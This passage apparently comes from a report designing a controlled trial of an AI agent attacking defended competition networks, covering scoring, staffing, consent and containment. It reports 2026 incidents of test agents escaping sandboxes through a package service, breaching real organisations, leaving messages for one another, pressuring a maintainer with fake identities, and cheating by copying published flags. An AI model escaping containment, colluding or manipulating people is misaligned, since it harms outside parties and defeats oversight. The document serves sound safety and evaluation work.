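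This would also work in a live trial. Officials could keep a running total of the agent's spending and report, for example, that it had reached one objective by $200 and four by $800. The agents in the study didn't know their budgets, and the agent in a trial shouldn't either. An agent that knew it had only $200 might spend it differently from the first $200 of a larger budget.

The prices in the study are a poor guide to the cost of a live attack, partly because extra spending helps more with some tasks than others. The researchers also tested the models on defensive investigations, where the models searched a company's logs to answer questions about past attacks. Doubling DeepSeek v4 Flash's spending limit from $2.10 to $4.20 raised its score on these tasks only from 73.0% to 73.9%. An attacker in an unfamiliar network also has to search through a lot of information, so spending more might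 help less than the Cybench results suggest.

Refusals complicate the comparison further. The study counted them as failures, and Claude Fable 5 scored zero on Cybench because it refused all 117 attempts before using a tool. A run like that would be cheap, but researchers could learn almost nothing from it about the cost of a successful attack. They should report refusals alongside the cost and count the money spent on failed attempts in that cost. If an agent spends $500 attacking each of ten networks and succeeds against two, the cost is $2,500 per success.

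The study's cost figures include model use and paid lookups, but not computing infrastructure or the time people spend reviewing the results. In a live trial, people's time could easily be the largest cost. Suppose an agent uses $800 of model calls and reaches four objectives, or $200 per objective. If someone supervises it for 16 hours at $100 an hour, the total rises to $2,400, or $600 per objective. A professional who charges $150 an hour for the same 16 hours and reaches six objectives costs $400 per objective. The agent therefore costs half as much per objective as the professional if supervision is left out, but 50% more if it is included.

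Which figure is more relevant depends on what the supervisor does. A criminal wouldn't pay somebody to keep an agent inside a competition network, but might pay somebody to restart it when it got stuck. The trial should record these two kinds of work separately and include only the second in the cost of the attack.

### The case for a single score

A single score forces organisers to decide how much each result matters, a decision they can avoid with a list of measures. It also gives players the clear goal they need, and most people would rather compete for a place on a scoreboard than for a good median eviction time.

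A list of measures also makes it easier to pick out a flattering result afterwards. Suppose an AI agent and a professional are equally good, and each of the seven measures has a 5% chance of showing a significant difference by luck. If the measures were independent, the chance of at least one such difference would be 1 − 0.95^7, or about 30%. The real chance would be somewhat lower because the measures are correlated. An agent that gets in sooner, for example, has more time to reach objectives.

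Cost in dollars, which Iannacone and Bridges propose, is probably the most sensible single score. Their model adds up the cost of the defenders' labour, the resources they use and the damage from attacks, including the effect of slow detection. A company can compare the total with its security budget, which it can't do with competition points. But Iannacone and Bridges acknowledge that accurate inputs are hard to find. A competition's customers are fictional, so the organisers would also have to invent the cost of losing them. Iannacone and Bridges also warn that reducing security to one number can encourage bad security, citing the calculation that an idle machine would have come third in the Cyber Grand Challenge.

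A better way to prevent selective reporting is to publish the measures, definitions and planned comparisons before the trial. Researchers should name one measure as the main result. The number of objectives reached within the time limit is probably the best choice, because software can verify it and it doesn't depend on how well the defenders keep records. The other measures would show whether the agent was quiet, destructive or expensive. A company that wanted a single figure could apply its own prices to the published results, but if only a total were published, nobody could tell from it what the attacker had done.

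The organisers should also look for ways to exploit the scoring rules. Price and colleagues recommend checking how a scoring formula treats teams that do nothing, only attack, only defend, or mix attack and defence. For a trial, the organisers could instead score imaginary attackers, such as one that never connects, one that only shuts down services, and one that takes the easiest flag and stops. If the attacker that never connects gets credit for disruption, the score probably includes disruption caused by the defenders' own mistakes.

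The players can still have a single score, based on working services, injects and intrusion response. It should give enough points for prompt tickets and confirmed evictions to make investigating an odd login worth a student's time. If some teams face the AI and others face a professional, the score shouldn't deduct points for the break-in itself, because teams with the stronger attacker would be more likely to lose. The same scoring rules must apply to every team. If reports earned more points for students facing the AI, they would have more reason to look for it, and researchers might wrongly conclude that the AI was easier to detect.

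## Which staffing and network designs suit a trial of an AI attacker

A trial could take most of its design from the collegiate competitions. Ten teams of eight would each inherit an identical copy of a neglected company network and defend it for 16 hours over two days while completing the same injects. An AI agent would attack five networks, and human professionals would attack the other five. Every attacker would start at the same time from a computer just outside the network, with no passwords or planted access, and look for the same hidden customer records.

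The organisers should choose at random which teams face the agent. They could first pair the teams by their results that season, the best two together, then the next two, and so on, and toss a coin to decide which team in each pair faces the agent. Pairing prevents the agent from facing all the weak teams by chance.

Five pairs would still make a small trial. If the agent and the professionals were equally good and no pair tied, the agent would do better in all five pairs about 3% of the time (1 in 32) and in at least four about 19% of the time, so only winning all five would be convincing. If the organisers repeated the trial with ten new teams, the agent could lose one pair and the result would still be convincing, because an equally good agent would do at least that well only about 1% of the time.

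### Staffing ten networks

| Role | People | Work during the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Blue teams | 80 | Eight defend each network and complete injects |
| Human red team | 10 | Two attack each of five networks |
| Agent operators | 2 | Start the agent and restart it after a crash |
| Safety officers | 3 | Take turns watching the agent, and can cut it off |
| Black team | 6 | Run the networks and restore broken machines |
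| White team | 14 | Ten observe one team each, four mark injects |
| Orange team | 10 | Play customers and employees |
| Assessors | 3 | Work out from the logs when each intrusion began and ended |

That makes 128 people, 48 of whom aren't defending. The design sets the number of defenders, and the ratio of two attackers per network comes from the 2013 national final. If teams compete from their own colleges, the trial needs ten observers, because NCCDC requires a judge who doesn't work or study there to be present at every remote site for the whole event. The other figures are estimates. A national final already has people in most of these roles, but the operators, safety officers and assessors would be new.

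Each pair of human attackers should include one person who knows Windows and one who knows Linux. The organisers should assign the pairs to networks at random, or the best pair might end up with the weakest team.

The defenders shouldn't know whether their attacker is a human or an AI. A team that knew it was facing an AI might concentrate on tricks that confuse language models, something few companies do. Some teams will probably guess from the attacker's speed. The organisers could ask every team for its guess at the end. If nine out of ten are right, they should assume that hiding the attacker's identity didn't affect any team's behaviour for long.

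### One agent on five networks

Identical copies of an agent can attack all five networks at once, which removes the differences in skill between human pairs. But the copies will tend to make the same mistakes. In 2025, a login screen showing an aquarium kept Claude out of a server, and a similar screen could stop all five copies.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that something on the shared network defeats every copy of the agent, and that each copy otherwise has a 75% chance of success. The agent then has a 60% chance against any one team. If the five results were independent, all five copies would fail about 1% of the time. With the shared weakness, they would all fail about 20% of the time. Five failures could therefore mean either that all five teams defended well or that the same screen confused every copy. Rehearsals would catch some of these faults, and a second trial on a differently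 built network would catch more.

The copies also have to work separately. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents that should have been working alone but left messages for one another on a shared software server. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an evaluation in which one agent left public notes offering to collaborate, and later agents found and reused its accounts. If one copy in a trial told the others which password worked, the five attacks would no longer be separate tests. The human pairs should not share their discoveries with other pairs either.

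The agent also needs a limit on its resources, just as a team is limited to eight people. Counting agents is a poor way to set that limit, because one agent can start many others. Anthropic attributes part of Claude's speed in a 2025 jeopardy contest to running several copies on different challenges, and wonders how fast it would have been with one copy for each of the 20.

A spending limit makes the agent easier to compare with people. Two professionals charging $150 an hour for 16 hours would cost $4,800 per network. The agent could have the same amount of model use per network, or $24,000 for all five, and the organisers would report how many copies it ran. The size of the limit can easily affect the result. In *CTFusion*, Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) entered agents in live jeopardy contests with a limit of about $3 per attempt, and running out of budget was one of the most common reasons for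 failure.

The organisers should also close the networks and pause the agent overnight, although they can't stop the human attackers from thinking about the problem after hours.

### What the agent's helpers may do

People spent a night repairing Mayhem in 2016 and redirected agents during the 23 matches on Battlegrounds, so it was hard to tell what the software had done alone. A trial needs a written list of what its human operators may do.

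The operators could restart the agent after a crash, with the same instructions and its own saved notes, and repair its connection to the model. They couldn't suggest a target, explain an error message or undo a mistake. If the agent got stuck on an animated login screen, it would have to get itself out. If it refused to attack, the operators could send one statement of authorisation that they had written before the trial. They would log every intervention, and researchers would report the results with and without the networks where an operator intervened.

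The rules should also specify which tools the agent can use, since these can matter more than human help. In a high-school contest in 2025, Claude made its slowest progress while a researcher typed information about the challenges into a chat window. It did much better when it could use a standard set of hacking tools directly.

### Whom the defenders represent

Students are the easiest defenders to recruit, but the organisers could also invite CTF experts or working security staff. Each choice would support a different claim.

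| Defenders | Closest real equivalent | Whom the result wouldn't cover |
|---|---|---|
| Students who expect an attack | A small IT team that has just taken over a badly kept network and knows somebody is after it | Staff who know their own systems, or who expect nothing |
| CTF experts | Security researchers and software makers who can find and repair flaws in code | Ordinary IT departments |
| Working security staff with their usual tools and time to prepare | Organisations with a similar team on watch | Organisations with nobody on watch |

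If students remove the agent quickly, a good professional team on a better network could probably do the same. A student loss would be less informative, because professionals might still stop the agent. A trial with working staff would test whether they could, but they would first need weeks to learn the trial network, and employers might not release forty people (five teams) for that long, let alone eighty. Volunteers would probably also be keener than their colleagues.

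None of these groups represents people who don't expect an attack. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) provides a little accidental evidence about them. In misconfigured tests, Anthropic's models broke into three real organisations. Anthropic managed to reach two of them, and neither had noticed. Two organisations are far too few to estimate a detection rate, and at least one of the three targets lacked several common security practices. Still, the incidents are a reason not to assume that a company would notice an attack as quickly as eight students who are expecting one.

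The organisers could make the defenders expect an attack less by telling them that one might come at any time in a two-week period, or not at all. This would suit working staff, who could watch the network as part of their normal shifts. Eight students couldn't keep watch for two weeks because they have classes.

### Consent and what the students get out of it

Students who enter a competition haven't thereby agreed to be research subjects, so they should know beforehand that an AI agent may attack them, that they won't learn whether it did until the end, and what the researchers will record. Because coaches choose the teams, a student should be able to refuse without the coach finding out why. Recruiting twelve students for eight positions, as NCCDC's rosters already allow, would let a student step aside without the team losing its place in the competition.

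An ethics board should review the plan. Lee and colleagues received an exemption from theirs, but they collected no personal information and made all their observations anonymously. A trial that follows eighty identifiable people for two days would probably need a full review.

The board should ask what the agent may do to the students. In AISI's evaluation, an agent researched the maintainers of a real software project and used fake identities to pressure one of them into accepting malicious code. In a trial, the agent should be allowed to deceive the fictional employees played by the orange team, but it shouldn't look up the students or write to their personal accounts.

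The students also came to learn. Debono argues that AI has damaged the learning in CTFs because beginners can have it solve the challenges that used to teach them. Defending against an agent could still be very good practice, but a team whose attacking agent stalls in the first hour would have two dull days. The human red team could attack all ten networks for a few hours after the measurements end, so that every team gets practice against an active attacker. A person, not the agent, should write the debriefs from the logs.

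### The sponsor's interest

The sponsor who pays for the model will most likely be the company that makes it. A company that wants to sell security products may hope the agent does well, while one that wants approval to release a model may prefer that it fail. Before the trial, the sponsor should therefore agree to publication and commit to a model version, its safeguards and a budget.

Hiring an outside testing company doesn't remove the conflict of interest, because the developers are its customers, but a contract can help. The SC Media commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* lists what security testing contracts normally cover, including targets, excluded systems and conditions for stopping. It argues that customers should also be able to find out months later whether a faulty set-up affected their test. For a trial, that means recording each network's exact configuration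 and who approved it.

That is a realistic concern. Anthropic announced its three incidents in July 2026 and then found a fourth, from January, in transcripts its first search had missed, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026).

### The test breaches of 2026

Agents in cyber tests reached real organisations in 2026 for three different reasons.

Internet access had been left on by mistake in tests run by Irregular, a company that evaluates models for AI developers. Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, so the models at first mistook the real systems they found for part of the exercise. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from Meta and OpenAI also compromised outside organisations during Irregular's tests. Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During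 Testing* (2026) quotes a statement in which Meta also blamed a misconfiguration. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that the name of an invented company in one scenario happened to match a real web domain.

OpenAI's test machines had no internet access, but a service that supplied them with software packages did. The agents exploited flaws in that service to escape the test environment. They compromised part of OpenAI's research infrastructure and systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

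AISI staff had deliberately given the agents internet access because a human attacker would have it. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. AISI says it has found no resulting harm.

Irregular puts its rate at fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, which would make five runs look safe. At AISI's rate of about 8%, five independent runs would have a 35% chance of including at least one such run. Neither figure applies directly to a trial, but they are so far apart that the organisers shouldn't plan around the lower one.

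### Keeping the agent on the competition network

The strongest models run on their developers' servers, so a trial can't be completely offline. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out rules for outside testers. By default, a test environment may connect only to the model's API (the service through which programs exchange text with the model), and the access keys stay outside the environment.

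In a trial, a control computer would pass the model's commands to an attack machine on the competition network and send the output back to the model. The attack machine would have no route to the internet. An agent that took full control of it could not get out of the competition network unless it also found a flaw in the control computer, which should therefore run as little software as possible.

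Software updates need similar care, because OpenAI's agents escaped through this kind of package supply. The organisers should copy the updates onto a server before the event and then disconnect that server from the internet. Each network should have its own read-only copy of the updates, because instances of the agent could use a shared, writable copy to leave one another messages.

Competitions normally leave two more openings, the students' internet access and the attackers' remote entry. The students could do their searches on separate computers, with no way to copy files or text between those and the competition machines. The organisers should supply and later wipe these computers, in case the agent persuades a student to type in something harmful. The five networks facing the agent don't need remote entry, because nobody else is attacking them. The human attackers could work on site.

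Tests without internet access can lose realism, as Irregular points out, because real attackers use the internet. A trial would have to accept some of that loss. The organisers could give the agent and the professionals the same offline library of manuals and attack tools. Both would probably do somewhat worse than with a search engine, but the comparison between them would be fair.

The agent's instructions should also set limits. Anthropic recommends writing these limits as orders, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment, which may be false. The organisers should check the names of their invented companies against real domains before every event, because somebody may have registered one since the previous event.

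An agent that can't find a solution to its task may look for one somewhere else, so Anthropic and AISI both want testers to confirm that a solution exists. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation behind its breach, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed in their messages. Ordinary tests can avoid this risk, but a trial on a defended network can't rely on a check at the start. Even if the hidden records are reachable then, good defenders will make them unreachable by the afternoon, so the agent is most likely to stray when the students are winning. The organisers should tell the agent that it may report that it has no way forward and stop, and that this won't count as disobeying orders.

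### Who can stop it

In June 2026, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity by its agents, and staff on call decided the evaluation could continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) dates the alert to two weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

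Thirty minutes is too long for a trial, because an agent could run hundreds of commands in that time. The safety officers should stop the agent first and investigate afterwards. They shouldn't work for the sponsor or be responsible for the schedule, because stopping a live event in front of 80 students would be embarrassing, and someone who had spent months organising it would be tempted to wait. Their switch should cut both the attack machine's network cable and the connection to the model, and they should practise using it.

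Software can make the first check on whether an AI attacker is staying within the permitted network. Irregular found that ordinary monitoring tools flag most of what a model does in a cyber test, because the model is supposed to attack. But a competition network has a fixed list of addresses, so a program can block any attempt to connect to an address not on the list and alert an officer. This wouldn't catch an agent that misused a permitted machine, so a person has to watch too.

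If one copy tries to leave, the officers should stop all five, because the others may be about to do the same. The trial could then lose half its results in a minute, so the organisers should book a spare day.

All of this takes time to build. AISI found its incident on 28 July and paused its highest-risk cyber tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026), published on 1 October, says that AISI could resume most of its evaluations that week, after several teams had worked on the changes with help from the NCSC. Competition volunteers would need more time or a lot of outside help.

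### Joining an existing event or running a new one

Entering an AI agent in an existing event is much cheaper, and Lee and colleagues worked out a considerate way to do it in jeopardy CTFs. They wanted to test six agents, each a different combination of model and software. Giving each agent its own account would have added six teams to the scoreboard, but if they had all shared one ordinary account, the first agent to solve a challenge would have marked it as solved for the rest.

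A proxy sat between the agents and the contest. It kept a separate record of each agent's progress and sent the organisers only the first correct flag for each challenge. It checked later flags itself. The human players saw one extra team, and each agent could still attempt every challenge from the beginning.

The three models, which date from 2024 and 2025, solved 5% to 7% of the live challenges, compared with 11% to 17% of those in an older public collection. Lee and colleagues can't tell how much of the gap came from difficulty and how much from models having seen the old answers. But when they gave one agent a web search tool for the old challenges, they counted 71 attempts to cheat, mostly by copying a flag from a published source. A trial on a reused network could have the same problem.

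The proxy wouldn't work for a defended network, which, unlike a puzzle, changes between attempts. Once an agent has broken into a blue team's mail server, the students change the passwords, and the next attacker faces a different network. Lee and colleagues didn't test the proxy on attack-defense or on-site events.

| | Existing collegiate event | Dedicated trial |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders | Already there and trying to win | Organisers must recruit them and perhaps pay them |
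| Attackers | The red team lead may move people around | Fixed pairs, assigned at random |
| Effect on students | The agent could decide who wins a title | No title at stake |
| Internet and remote entry | Part of the event | Organisers can remove both |
| Stopping the agent | Interrupts a championship | Costs the researchers data |

Some organisers won't want an AI at all. After helping run a 2026 CTF that banned language models, sylvie wrote a retrospective on how well the organisers enforced the ban.

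As a compromise, the agent could attack only unranked exhibition teams. These teams could use copies of the competition's network and receive the same injects, and the agent's behaviour wouldn't affect who won the title. But the ranked teams facing the human red team would be a poor comparison group, because they had qualified and the exhibition teams probably hadn't. This arrangement would suit a rehearsal held mainly to test whether the equipment works.

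A dedicated event in May would be better for the measured trial. The collegiate season ends in April, so teams that lost at the regionals would still be in practice, and the organisers would know how each had placed. They could also build the network from scratch without fitting it around a championship.
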